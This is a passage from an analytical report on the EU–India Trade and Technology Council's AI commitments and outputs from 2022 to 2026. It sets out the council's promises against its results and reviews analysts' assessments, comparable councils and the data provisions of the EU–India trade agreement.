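# The EU–India Trade and Technology Council's record in AI governance

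## What is the council, and what has it produced on AI?

The EU–India Trade and Technology Council is a forum in which European commissioners and Indian ministers coordinate on trade, technology and economic security. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it in New Delhi on 25 April 2022, and it formally began on 6 February 2023. It is India's first such council and the EU's second, after one with the United States that dates from June 2021. *EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (Delivorias, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that experts saw the council partly as a way for the EU to depend less on China and for India to depend less on Russia.

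Ministers have held three full meetings, in May 2023, February 2025 and July 2026, and each joint statement has included AI. The results on AI are limited to a supercomputing project of about €5 million, which began outside the council, and some exchange between officials. The council's public record contains no shared AI standard, test or tool.

The EU and India approach AI with different laws and institutions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act. The IndiaAI Mission, an Indian government programme of 2024, funds computing power, models, data sets and safety tools. By mid-2026 it had brought in more than 38,000 graphics processors for Indian developers and researchers, according to *Can the EU and India build AI together?* (2026), an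 analysis by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia. The AI Office is therefore not a natural counterpart to the IndiaAI Mission, because it mainly supervises AI while the Mission mainly funds it.

### Who sits on it, and why it cannot make law

The Council of the EU's *Joint Statement on the establishment of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023) contains the founding rules. (The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, is a separate body.) The EU commissioners for digital technology and trade chair the Trade and Technology Council's meetings with India's ministers for external affairs, commerce and information technology, though the line-up varies slightly between meetings. In July 2026, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations*, the chairs were Henna Virkkunen, Maroš Šefčovič and Ekaterina Zaharieva, the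 commissioner for research, for the EU, and S. Jaishankar, Piyush Goyal and Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, for India.

Three working groups of officials do the work between meetings:

- Working Group 1 covers strategic technologies, digital governance and digital connectivity. AI belongs here, on a list that also includes semiconductors, 6G, cloud systems, cyber security and digital skills.
- Working Group 2 covers green and clean energy technologies.
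- Working Group 3 covers trade, investment and resilient value chains.

Senior officials lead Working Group 1. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2023) put the top civil servant of the electronics and IT ministry in charge of the Indian side. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, co-chaired the group's meeting in October 2025. His department includes the European AI Office, and the electronics and IT ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission, so the two chairs together could order most of the joint AI work that ministers have promised. The founding rules also allowed the group to absorb an older EU–India task force on AI. In its brief, the Indian ministry says the council has taken over several earlier dialogues but does not name the task force.

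The council has no power over anyone. Its terms of reference describe it as a "high-level coordination platform". EU legislation needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and Indian legislation needs the approval of the Indian Parliament. Ministers adopt joint statements at council meetings. The Commission classed the first as a non-binding instrument when it gave member states early notice of the text, in the Council of the EU's *Intention to negotiate a non-binding instrument (NBI)* (2023). Research money comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and from Indian ministries. Even the trade talks ran separately, and the council only received reports on them. A promise on AI therefore has an effect only if the Commission or an Indian ministry uses its own powers and budget to follow it up.

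The rules also require a meeting at least once a year, and the two sides have not kept to that. Eastern Eye's *India, EU 'committed to deepening partnership'* reported in May 2023 that the next meeting would be in early 2024, but it took place 21 months after the first. In February 2025 the chairs agreed to meet again within a year, but they took more than 16 months.

### The AI wording from 2023 to 2026

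At the first meeting, in Brussels on 16 May 2023, ministers made two commitments on AI. ANI's *India, EU to coordinate within Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), citing the joint statement, reported that they would coordinate within the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative for applied AI research, and "explore" bilateral cooperation on trustworthy and responsible AI, including in research. "Trustworthy AI" is the EU's term for AI that is lawful, safe, transparent and under human oversight. In the Commission's own release, preserved in CDE Almería's *First EU-India Trade and Technology Council*, the partners committed to "seek cooperation" on it. Neither version assigned the task to a particular body or set a date.

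The chairs reviewed progress by video call on 24 November 2023. The main news that day was an agreement on semiconductors. AI does not appear in the Commission's release, reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission and India sign agreement on semiconductors*. In his public summary, carried in LatestLY's *India, EU sign MoU on semiconductors*, Jaishankar referred to progress in "digital and strategic technologies" without giving more detail.

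By the second full meeting, in New Delhi on 28 February 2025, the AI Act was law and the IndiaAI Mission existed, and the council's wording on AI had become much more definite. According to the *Joint statement on the second meeting of the EU-India Trade and Technology* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission "agreed to deepen cooperation" and to exchange information on open research questions in developing trustworthy AI. The two sides would also work more closely on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, and run joint projects "such as developing tools and frameworks for ethical and responsible AI". This is the council's most specific language on AI. It identified who would do the work and what kind of output to expect, but set no deadline or budget.

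Working Group 1 met eight months later, on 31 October 2025. The European Commission's *EU-India discuss progress in shared digital priorities* (2025) lists AI among the topics discussed, along with digital skills and high-performance computing, but reports no result on AI.

The most detailed AI commitments come from the leaders and not from the council. At the EU–India summit of 27 January 2026, which also concluded the negotiations for a free trade agreement, they adopted "Towards 2030", the Strategic Agenda. Its five-pillar structure came from a joint proposal that the European Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief had made in September 2025. The full text is in the Council of the EU's *EU-India Summit (New Delhi, 27 January 2026)* (2026). Its AI clauses fall into several groups:

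- Research and data: cooperation on large language models, multilingual language data sets, AI training data and AI for healthcare, agriculture and climate action.
- Safety: closer work between the European AI Office, the IndiaAI Mission and the India AI Safety Institute (the Indian government's centre of technical expertise on the subject) to "expand AI safety, testing, and evaluation".
- Hardware: design and prototyping of semiconductors for AI applications, and mutual access to supercomputers with common benchmarking standards.
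- Diplomacy: coordination in the UN and other forums on AI governance, and joint work for the AI Impact Summit that India was about to host.

The safety clause goes further than anything the council had adopted, since ministers had never before mentioned testing or evaluation of AI. The word "expand" is odd because the council's statements included no earlier joint testing. According to a footnote, the Agenda creates no financial commitments and no legally binding rights or obligations. The leaders assigned the council to review progress on the technology pillar, so its work now includes the AI clauses on research, safety and hardware.

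Ministers met in Brussels less than six months later, on 15 July 2026, and the wording on AI became weaker. The European Commission's *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council* (2026) summarises the AI item as "exploring best practices for AI innovation, such as in healthcare". Digital Policy Alert's *EU-India adopted a joint statement following Trade and Technology Council third meeting* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, describes an agreement to continue exchanging best practices on AI adoption. Ministers agreed only to explore a Joint AI Roadmap, though The Tribune's *India, EU reaffirm strategic partnership at 3rd Trade and Technology Council* lists an "AI roadmap" in its summary of the meeting, which could be mistaken for an agreed plan.

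The July 2026 statement no longer mentions the European AI Office, the IndiaAI Mission, large language models or the joint tools for responsible AI. The emphasis has moved from developing trustworthy AI to getting AI into use. The commissioners' comments to the press fit this reading. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioners Šefčovič and Zaharieva*, Virkkunen's main point on AI is the declaration from the AI Impact Summit, which was not the council's work. Zaharieva, describing "what we did deliver", named the Horizon Europe talks, a startup partnership, a hub for electric-vehicle testing and €60 million for research, but not AI.

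In their July 2026 text, the ministers did not report what had come of the promises of February 2025, but this does not mean that the two bodies have stopped working together. The Strategic Agenda still assigns them a joint task, and the council still has to review it. The verb "continue" in the July commitment also implies that they were already exchanging some practices.

### What came of the cooperation between the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission

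None of the council's later accounts mentions any output from this cooperation. The Commission's note on the October 2025 meeting, its July 2026 release and the commissioners' remarks list no joint paper, data set, model evaluation or tool from the two bodies. The July 2026 brief from India's foreign ministry does not mention the cooperation at all, though it covers parliamentary visits and space missions in detail. Officials can exchange information for years without publishing anything, so these omissions are only weak evidence that no meetings or calls took place. They are stronger evidence that the "tools and frameworks" were not produced, because these would be of little use unpublished.

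One possible exception is an "India-EU joint initiative on explainable and robust AI", which CEIAS cites as an example of supervised testing. CEIAS gives no participants, budget or date for it and does not connect it with the council, so there is not enough evidence to count it as a council result. Most of the other concrete cases in the same analysis are deals between companies, such as the AI laboratory that the Indian firm HCLTech opened in Munich with SAP, or agreements between India and individual member states such as France and Germany.

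### GANANA

GANANA is the one funded project that the council can point to in connection with AI. In it, European and Indian researchers adapt scientific software to run well on each other's supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *GANANA*, the project page of the EU's supercomputing body, gives a budget of €4,999,523 and a start date of 1 February 2025. KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, coordinates the project. According to PDC's *GANANA*, a page from KTH's computing centre, the machines include LUMI in Finland, LEONARDO in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and AIRAWAT, an Indian platform for AI research. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists India's state computing centre and its weather service among the partners. The work covers natural hazards, climate and biomedicine, and after a launch symposium in May 2025 the partners planned to exchange staff as well as computing time (PDC's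 *GANANA*, 2025).

Whether the council can take credit for it depends on the order of events:

1. EU and Indian leaders committed to work together on quantum and high-performance computing on 8 May 2021, almost a year before anyone announced the council.
2. The Commission and the Indian IT ministry signed an Intent of Cooperation on 21 November 2022, the date in Digital Watch's *The EU signs an intent of cooperation on quantum technologies with India*. That was eleven weeks before the council formally began.
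3. Ministers included supercomputing projects on climate, natural hazards and bioinformatics in the council's first joint statement in May 2023.
4. Progress had stalled until February 2024, according to Digital Watch's *India and the EU collaborate on High-Performance Computing*, when the EU activated its half of the pact. EuroHPC JU's *New call supporting EU-India cooperation* (2024) offered up to €5 million from Horizon Europe, and the Indian ministry ran a call of its own.
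5. GANANA started on 1 February 2025. Four weeks later, at the council's second meeting, the two sides confirmed funding for it, as the European Commission's *Key outcomes of the second EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2025) records.

GANANA comes from the Intent of Cooperation, and the council adopted it afterwards. ERA-LEARN's *EU-India Partnership* says the funding call's objective is to support the implementation of the Intent. There is some room for argument, because the European Commission's *India and EU sign Intent of Cooperation Agreement* linked the signing to the decision to set up the council, and the European signatory, Viola, later co-chaired Working Group 1. The ministers' attention in May 2023 may also have helped revive the stalled Intent, although none of these accounts credits them with that. On balance, GANANA seems to run alongside the council, with its approval.

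GANANA also barely counts as an AI project, since its stated tasks are to extend and speed up simulation software. CEIAS presents it as a notable example of research cooperation in AI, and the Commission expects it to help build "capacities for AI applications". The project does not deal with how either side governs AI.

### The promises set against the results

The table sorts each AI promise by the furthest step the public record supports. "Statement" means leaders or ministers wrote the aim down and the public record shows no further step. "Exchange of information" means officials shared knowledge or practice. A "funded joint project" has partners and a budget. A "shared instrument" is a standard, test, tool or signed arrangement that both sides can use.

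| Promise on AI | Date | What the record shows | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate within the Global Partnership on AI | May 2023 | Delivorias described coordination as under way in January 2024; the 2025 statement does not mention it | Exchange of information |
| Explore cooperation on trustworthy and responsible AI | May 2023 | Repeated in 2025 and January 2026 | Statement |
| Supercomputing research, later linked to AI | May 2023, February 2025 | GANANA, about €5 million from the EU; origin outside the council | Funded joint project |
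| AI Office and IndiaAI Mission to exchange information on research questions | February 2025 | AI on the agenda of Working Group 1 in October 2025; no published output in the council's accounts | Exchange of information at most |
| Cooperate on large language models | February 2025, January 2026 | No joint model or data set in the council's accounts | Statement |
| Develop tools and frameworks for responsible AI | February 2025 | None in the council's accounts | Statement |
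| Expand AI safety, testing and evaluation | January 2026 | Absent from the Commission's account of July 2026 | Statement |
| Design semiconductors for AI applications | January 2026 | General semiconductor cooperation continues; no AI chip project in the council's accounts | Statement |
| Exchange best practice in AI adoption, possibly in healthcare | July 2026 | Ministers agreed to "continue", which implies earlier exchange | Exchange of information |
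| Explore a Joint AI Roadmap | July 2026 | Agreement to explore | Statement |

No AI entry reaches the last step. Only one entry is on the third step, and it is the hardest to count as the council's work or as being about AI. The two lowest steps are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because the evidence for an exchange usually comes from its participants. Moving an entry or two between those steps would not change the overall findings much.

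### What the council produced outside AI

The council has no legal powers or budget, but it has produced more than statements on subjects other than AI, including some handled by the same working group.

Electronic signatures are the clearest case of a joint statement leading to a signed text. In February 2025 ministers stressed the need for each side to recognise the other's e-signatures, so that companies could sign contracts across the border. By January 2026 the two sides had signed an administrative arrangement on advanced electronic signatures and seals, and the Strategic Agenda calls for its implementation. In July 2026 ministers were still asking for technical work on interoperability and mutual recognition, now including digital wallets. The February 2025 statement's passages on AI did not lead to a signed text within a year.

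The semiconductor memorandum came earlier, in November 2023, about two months after the September target ministers had set that May. Under it, the two sides share information on their chip industries, including public subsidies, and look for opportunities for joint research and training. Accounts of the signing date differ. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves MoU between India and the European Commission on Working Arrangements*, a note from the Indian prime minister's office, gives 21 November. Delivorias gives 23 November, and ERA Portal Austria's *EU and India sign agreement on semiconductors* (2023) gives the 24th, the day of the stock-taking call. CEIAS gives January 2024, apparently confusing the signing with the Indian cabinet's approval, which MLex's *Indian cabinet approves EU-India memorandum on semiconductors ecosystem* (2024) reported on 18 January.

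The largest sum is in Working Group 2, where Horizon Europe and Indian funders are putting about €60 million over four years into joint research on recycling electric-vehicle batteries, marine plastic litter and making hydrogen from waste. That is about twelve times the EU budget for GANANA. As ministers described them, none of the three calls is about AI. The litter call comes closest because it funds technologies to detect, measure and analyse waste in water, and researchers could well use machine learning for that.

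In July 2026 the two sides also agreed to set up an innovation hub for electric-vehicle charging and testing to help align their standards, and they opened formal negotiations on India's association to Horizon Europe. Association could matter more for AI than anything the ministers have written about it, because Indian institutions could then join European research projects in AI and other fields on an equal footing. Zaharieva hoped to conclude the talks by the beginning of October 2026 so that India could take part from the start of 2027. In its release, the Commission gave a deadline of the end of 2026, which ministers also set for upgrading the council.

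## How do analysts judge the record, and are they right?

Most analysts think the council has delivered less than its ministers promised. The record on AI supports this view, although hardly any of them checked it promise by promise. Their judgements of the council as a whole are less consistent, and the harshest, by the former Indian ambassador Gurjit Singh, goes further than the source it cites.

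### Judgements of the whole council

Karthik Nachiappan (2024), in *EU-India Trade and Technology Council: The Path Ahead*, a brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, wrote that the council was not yet "on a path to deliver on its objectives". The main evidence was that there was no imminent plan for public–private projects, in AI or in the other technologies on the council's list. Nachiappan added that Indian expectations were modest anyway. Ten months later, in *The EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2025), Nachiappan wrote that the council had "underperformed", and pointed to clashing rules on data and competition, the lack of a trade agreement and too few joint projects between firms. Neither brief reviews what the council had produced, so both are better read as arguments about what it needs in order to work. Both omit the semiconductor memorandum, and the second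 also omits GANANA, which had been running for seven months by then.

The most thorough assessment is *Tapping into the Momentum* (Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo, 2025), a May 2025 brief from the New Delhi office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. It draws on the joint statements, policy documents and interviews with three specialists, all of whom work on European trade or technology policy. Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo judge that "translating intent into impact remains a work in progress". They credit the semiconductor memorandum with helping supply chains and urge India to carry through its pledge to GANANA. They had little evidence on AI. They call the cooperation between the European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission "a welcome start", which was reasonable three months after ministers had announced it.

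*EU's new India strategy*, Singh's October 2025 article for the Indian foreign-policy think tank Gateway House, says the council has produced "announcements rather than actionable projects" and risks becoming a forum for "managed dialogue". *Fair and balanced EU-India relations*, an undated 9DASHLINE commentary, also says the council has "underperformed". It attributes this to India wanting to scale technology up quickly while Europe starts with regulation and standards.

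Nicolas Blarel, a political scientist at Leiden University, wrote *Advancing a Resilient India–EU Technology Partnership Beyond Trade* (2026) after the January 2026 summit, as a brief for the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political foundation. He sees promise in the partnership but faults the way the council works. He argues that its three working groups split up problems that belong together, and that officials dominate while firms, startups and research institutes have too small a part.

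The only assessment later than the July 2026 meeting is *India–EU Trade and Technology Council* (Hughes, 2026), a light paper written during an internship at the Indian think tank IMPRI. Hughes finds an "implementation gap" and notes that several initiatives are still at the stage of dialogue, negotiation or pilot projects. Hughes also treats the growth of EU–India trade as a sign of the council's performance, which is hard to accept because trade would have changed for many reasons even without the council.

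In *Renewing the EU-India Strategic Compact*, a brief for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in New Delhi, Narlikar and Sahni (2025) call the strategic partnership "largely underwhelming". They are judging the entire relationship, from defence to migration. The brief discusses neither the council nor AI, though its judgment could be mistaken for a verdict on the council.

### Judgements of the work on AI

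Only two of the assessments concentrate on AI, and both look at EU–India cooperation in general, of which the council is a part.

In *From Strategy to Implementation*, a brief from the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin dated 24 March 2026, Baum and Sharma (2026) find that cooperation on AI "remains largely at the level of strategic intent". They do not list what the council had or had not produced, so the verdict rests on their reading of the official texts. They recommend that the two sides jointly fund benchmarks in European and Indian languages, agree on data quality standards and build open multilingual models. These proposals are more telling than the verdict, because Baum and Sharma write as though all of this work had yet to begin, even though ministers had promised to cooperate on large language models thirteen months earlier.

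According to the last page of the brief, Amazon supports the network of think tanks behind it. Amazon sells cloud computing in both markets, but its funding does not seem to have shaped the verdict. Baum and Sharma want Indian startups to rent European computing power as an alternative to American providers, which is hardly in Amazon's interest. The funding may have had more influence on the choice of subject, since the brief covers computing, data and skills but includes little about regulation.

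The more hopeful assessments do not really contradict this. CEIAS, writing in June 2026, argues that cooperation on AI already "extends significantly beyond diplomatic engagement". Its assessment names the most actual AI projects, but most of them belong to companies or member states. CEIAS, too, concludes that the partnership has to move beyond joint statements and start building models and sharing infrastructure.

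*Full-stack ahead* (2025), from ECDPM, a European think tank on international cooperation, predicts "a bright future" for the technology partnership but acknowledges that official exchanges have dominated the council. It describes ECDPM's own discussion of AI in Brussels on 31 October 2025, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. The event is itself a small piece of evidence, because officials of the two sides exchanged information on AI policy there, if only in public and at a think tank's invitation. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, and Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office both spoke, a few hours before the meeting of Working Group 1, and Krishnan said that India would publish its AI governance framework within days.

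*Living with Friction* (Bomassi, 2026), from the EU's own foreign-policy institute, offers a different standard by arguing that technology cooperation is most viable through practical work in particular fields, not through alignment. By that standard, the lack of common AI rules is not a failure. But this does not help the council much, because joint tools and tests are the kind of practical work Bomassi has in mind, and the council has none to show in AI.

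| Author | Date | Subject of the verdict | Evidence used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachiappan | November 2024 | Whole council | General reasoning; no list of outputs | Not on a path to deliver |
| Narlikar and Sahni | January 2025 | Whole EU–India partnership | Official roadmap, trade and investment figures | "Largely underwhelming" |
| Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo | May 2025 | Whole council | Statements, policy texts, three interviews, some outputs | Work in progress |
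| Nachiappan | September 2025 | Whole council | General reasoning; no list of outputs | "Underperformed" |
| Singh | October 2025 | Whole council | The Böll brief | Announcements instead of projects |
| ECDPM | Late 2025 | Technology partnership | Its own event, official contacts | Promising, but dominated by officials |
| Blarel | After 12 February 2026 | Technology partnership and council | Structure of the council, a few outputs | Promising, but needs reform |
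| Baum and Sharma | March 2026 | AI cooperation | Official strategies and statements | Largely strategic intent |
| CEIAS | June 2026 | AI cooperation | Named projects, mostly outside the council | Real activity, but must go beyond statements |
| Hughes | After July 2026 | Whole council | Official releases, trade figures | Gap between commitments and outcomes |

Six of the ten analyses predate the summit of 27 January 2026, so the analysts could not know that the trade negotiations would succeed or that leaders would adopt a clause on AI testing. Singh's description of the trade agreement as stalled was out of date within three months. The four later analyses, written with this information, still describe a gap between promises and results.

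The ten analysts are also not fully independent of one another. Singh relies on the Böll brief, and Blarel's criticism of the working groups closely resembles the brief's, down to the comparison with a US–India initiative. Agreement among the ten is therefore weaker evidence than ten separate judgments would be, and the case against the council's work on AI rests more on the missing outputs than on the number of critics.

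### Does the evidence support Singh's wording?

Singh's sentence about announcements cites the Böll brief, which supports part of it. Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo write that disputes over data flows, sustainability rules and intellectual property "limit tangible outcomes", that procedural barriers get in the way, and that the council's approach is "regulation-heavy". They do not write that announcements have replaced projects, and they name projects that the council supports. They also find coordination problems on both sides, whereas Singh mentions only divisions within the EU.

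As a description of the whole council, the phrase was already too strong in October 2025, when GANANA was under way, and it has become less accurate since. In July 2026 officials replied to this kind of criticism without naming any critic. In the remarks by Virkkunen and colleagues, Virkkunen spoke of a move "from dialogue to practical cooperation", and Zaharieva insisted that the two sides were "not just talking about cooperation". Jaishankar (2026) gave the most useful detail in *Press remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar*, saying that the joint research on hydrogen, marine pollution and battery recycling had reached validation at pilot scale, which puts that work beyond the announcement stage.

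In her reply, Zaharieva also implicitly conceded that the council's meetings had not been practical enough, saying that the two sides had agreed in Delhi, half a year earlier, to make them "really practical".

The officials had no such answer for AI. Virkkunen put AI first in a list of topics with "concrete follow-up actions", but the actions on AI were to exchange best practices and explore a roadmap. Jaishankar did not mention AI. Singh's phrase is close to accurate for the council's work on AI, though it is unfair to its work on batteries and hydrogen.

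### Do the critics' explanations fit AI?

Analysts often criticize the council's design for keeping its working groups too separate and giving firms too little say. Both criticisms are plausible for the council as a whole, but they don't explain much about its record on AI.

Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo call the division into three working groups "artificial" and warn that it could paralyse decisions. For example, an electric vehicle's battery concerns the green technology group, its chips the digital group and its tariffs the trade group. AI governance does not have this problem because it falls entirely under Working Group 1, whose chairs could have started a joint test of a language model without asking the other groups.

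The complaint about firms' absence is stronger where the aim is investment or new products. Nachiappan suggests that joint business projects could also help officials bridge their differences over regulation by giving each side real cases to work from. But ministers assigned the promised "tools and frameworks" for responsible AI to two public bodies. Companies would have been useful for testing such tools, but their absence did not stop the two bodies from drafting one.

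The lack of any deadline, budget or duty to report better explains the council's record on AI. The Böll brief comes close to this explanation when it recommends that a committee of senior officials from both sides regularly supervise the council's work, and Hughes asks for timelines and measurable indicators. Differences between EU and Indian AI law may also have contributed, as several of the critics suggest.

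### The planned reform

The Strategic Agenda of January 2026 provides for an upgrade of the council, and in July ministers promised to finalise the upgrade by the end of the year. The European Commission says the priorities are stronger strategic value chains and deeper engagement with business.

Organising work by value chain means following a product through all its stages instead of dividing work by policy field. For AI, officials would start with minerals and chips, then move to computing power and telecoms, and end with the models and the rules for data and platforms. ECDPM, which had lobbied for this approach, reported in late 2025 that Working Group 1 was already using it. If so, the reform would extend the approach to the rest of the council.

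Business engagement has also begun ahead of the reform. The first EU–India Tech Business Forum met in New Delhi in June 2026 with more than 100 companies, and AI was on its programme. Digital Watch's *EU and India deepen digital cooperation through Tech Business Forum* places the forum under the council's framework. A month later, ministers held a business roundtable alongside their meeting for the first time, and Jaishankar hoped to continue the practice.

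The two sides do not appear to have agreed the terms of the upgrade yet, or at least have not published them. Senior diplomats reviewed the whole Strategic Agenda in New Delhi on 9 November 2026. According to IANS's *India and EU review FTA, investment pact, IMEC at Strategic Partnership meeting* (2026), their joint press release mentions discussion of the council and of AI but no agreement on reform. Modi's December visit to Brussels to sign the trade agreement would be an obvious occasion to announce a deal on reform.

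Based on what is known so far, the reform addresses the complaints about separate working groups and absent firms, but it would do less for AI governance. A value-chain approach suits AI chips and computing power, where the two sides want secure supplies. Under that approach, officials could easily leave out a shared safety test because it isn't part of a supply chain. Deeper business engagement is also more likely to produce pilot projects and investment than common standards, unless someone asks the companies to test the same systems by the same methods.

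Ministers took one step towards supervision in July by telling the working groups to report regularly on progress. If those reports are public and cover each commitment separately, they would meet much of what Hughes and the Böll brief recommend. The Commission's release does not commit anyone to publishing them.

### The comparison with the EU–US council

According to Nachiappan, the EU–India council is modelled loosely on the EU's earlier one with the United States. The older council produced more on AI, and did so faster.

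The EU–US Trade and Technology Council first met in September 2021. Fourteen months later, on 1 December 2022, the EU and the US published a Joint Roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. It planned work on common definitions, cooperation on standards and measurement tools, and the monitoring of AI risks. Expert groups took up the work, and the two sides published a list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and an updated edition in April 2024. On the scale applied earlier to the EU–India promises, this list is a shared instrument. The EU and India were still only agreeing to explore an AI roadmap 38 months after their own council first met.

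The success was modest. A glossary helps regulators understand each other, but it does not test any AI system, and the more ambitious plans for common measurement tools do not seem to have led to a comparable public result. The April 2024 meeting was the last before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The council had no legal powers and the roadmap was not binding, so the work depended on both governments wanting to continue it.

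The Americans also started with an advantage. Their standards agency, NIST, was about to publish a framework for managing AI risk when the roadmap came out, so the experts had two developed approaches to compare. India announced its AI Safety Institute only in January 2025. This is a fair excuse for the EU–India council's first two years but a weaker one for the period since then. A list of shared terms would need neither a large budget nor a change in the law.

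### The comparison with the US–India initiative

Critics more often contrast the council with the US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). The US and Indian governments announced iCET in May 2022 and launched it in January 2023 under their national security councils. Singh credits iCET with progress in semiconductor manufacturing, critical minerals and defence innovation.

None of those three is AI governance. The critics' fullest account of iCET, Sánchez-Cacicedo's *How to Leverage the EU–India Partnership on Critical and Emerging Technologies?* (2025), lists AI among the initiative's fields and describes exhibitions, hackathons and pitching sessions that brought companies together. Its main success story is INDUS-X, a programme for defence startups, and it includes no joint AI standard, safety test or evaluation. The Böll brief, which Sánchez-Cacicedo co-wrote, describes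 iCET's approach to regulation as "light-touch" and led by industry, so common rules for AI were never the initiative's purpose.

iCET also did not protect India from American controls on AI hardware. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in the second of three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips, which meant licences and special authorisation for data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

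In February 2025 Trump and Modi launched a follow-up called TRUST, which gives AI a larger role and aims at investment and fewer regulatory barriers. But by late 2025, according to ECDPM, "contentious tariff negotiations" dominated US–India relations, and Indian companies were looking more to Europe. Singh drew the contrast in the same months but does not mention any of this.

The EU would find it hard to copy even the parts of iCET that worked well. Sánchez-Cacicedo warns that the American model grew out of decades of defence ties and business investment, whereas EU member states largely control their own foreign and security policy. France has come closest, with its own defence startup programme with India.

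The EU and India could more easily copy the way INDUS-X assigns responsibility. Each government made a specific unit in its defence ministry responsible for the programme, which according to Sánchez-Cacicedo made progress "actionable and reviewable". The EU and India took a similar step for AI in February 2025 by naming the responsible bodies, but they gave them no deadline.

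## Did the trade talks and the data dispute hold back work on AI?

The trade talks and the data dispute probably did not hold back work on AI by much. The talks took up some of the time of the council's ministers. Joint work on personal data is also slower because India has no adequacy decision, which is a European Commission finding that a country protects personal data well enough to receive it without extra safeguards. But the two sides could still have written a shared AI test or a list of common terms, since neither needs a trade agreement or much personal data.

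### The trade talks

The EU and India began negotiating a free trade agreement in 2007, suspended the talks in 2013, resumed them in 2022 and concluded them on 27 January 2026, according to the European Commission. Chanda and Gupta (2020) attribute the 2013 suspension to several disputes. India offered too little access for European cars, wine and spirits, and refused to negotiate on investment separately from trade. The main obstacle for India's service industries was the EU's refusal to recognise India as a safe destination for personal data.

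The second attempt at a free trade agreement took 14 formal rounds between July 2022 and October 2025. Negotiators agreed in principle on digital trade at the twelfth round, in July 2025 (Mishra, 2025, *India, EU Resolve Digital Differences in FTA Talks*). They still had "substantial differences" over sustainable development at that point.

The agreement is not yet in force. In September 2026, the Commission asked member states to authorise its signature, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-India trade deal promises €4b in tariff savings, still faces hurdles* (2026). The two sides plan to sign it in Brussels on 16 December. The EU's ambassador to India, Jean-Eric Paquet, said the European Parliament would start its scrutiny immediately after the signing, according to Times of Oman's *India-EU FTA 'ready' for Dec 16 signing during PM Modi's Brussels visit* (2026). He expects the agreement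 to enter into force in the first half of 2027.

### What the agreement covers

The Indian Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026), which lawyers may still adjust before the signing, contains no right to move data freely between the EU and India. It also does not ban data localisation, the practice of requiring companies to keep data inside a country. Under Article 9.5, each side keeps its own privacy rules, including those on sending personal data abroad. Within five years of the agreement taking effect, the two sides must reassess whether to add provisions on "the free flow of data".

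The EU had asked for more. A Commission document reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)336* (2022) lists India among the countries to which the EU had submitted its provisions on data flows. Some Indian campaigners objected. IT for Change's *Civil Society Roundtable Consultation* (2022) argued that unrestricted flows threaten a country's productive capacity even where privacy safeguards apply. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* also leaves rules on data flows to later talks, so the gap seems to reflect general Indian policy more than a quarrel with the EU.

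The chapter mentions AI once, in a footnote to Article 9.9 on source code. That article stops either government from demanding a company's source code as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. Regulators, courts and official testing bodies can still demand the code for an investigation, inspection or examination, if they are enforcing a law with a legitimate public purpose. The footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among such purposes.

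In *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) argues that these exceptions apply only after something has gone wrong, so Indian regulators could not routinely audit European AI systems before their release. Kushe contrasts this with the UK–India agreement, which mentions "algorithmic accountability", and with the access that the EU's AI Act gives European authorities.

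The text gives Indian regulators more room than Kushe suggests. The exception expressly covers demands for code as a condition of import or sale, which is when a pre-market check would happen, and regulators can inspect without suspecting an offence. Kushe also does not discuss the footnote on AI. India would still need a law or regulation for its inspectors to enforce, and it has no general AI law. As Kushe points out, the chapter does not require companies to keep the logs an auditor would need, but it leaves India free to require this itself.

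None of this would block a joint safety test. The agreement lets companies hand over source code voluntarily, and testers can often evaluate a model by running it, without seeing the code.

Signing the agreement in 2023 would not have produced such a test either, because the text does not oblige either side to cooperate on AI. Article 9.13 lists subjects on which the two sides may exchange information, from spam to digital government. AI is not on the list, though they can add it. The chapter mentions the Trade and Technology Council only in connection with digital identity.

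### Why India wants an adequacy decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. If the Commission finds that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, Article 45 allows transfers there without extra safeguards. The Commission must consider the country's laws, public authorities' access to data, and whether an independent regulator enforces the rules.

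According to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, the procedure starts with a proposal from the Commission. The European Data Protection Board then gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts the decision. The European Parliament and the member states can later ask the Commission to amend or withdraw it.

India has wanted the EU to recognise its data protection as adequate, a status its ministers used to call "data secure", since the first round of trade talks. Its IT and back-office companies process European customers' data from India, and without this status each contract needs additional safeguards. A report that the EU commissioned in 2010 did not recommend granting it, according to an Indian government statement carried by Tax Management India. The law firm Pinsent Masons cited an Indian commerce official who complained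 that the EU would not grant the status until India changed its systems.

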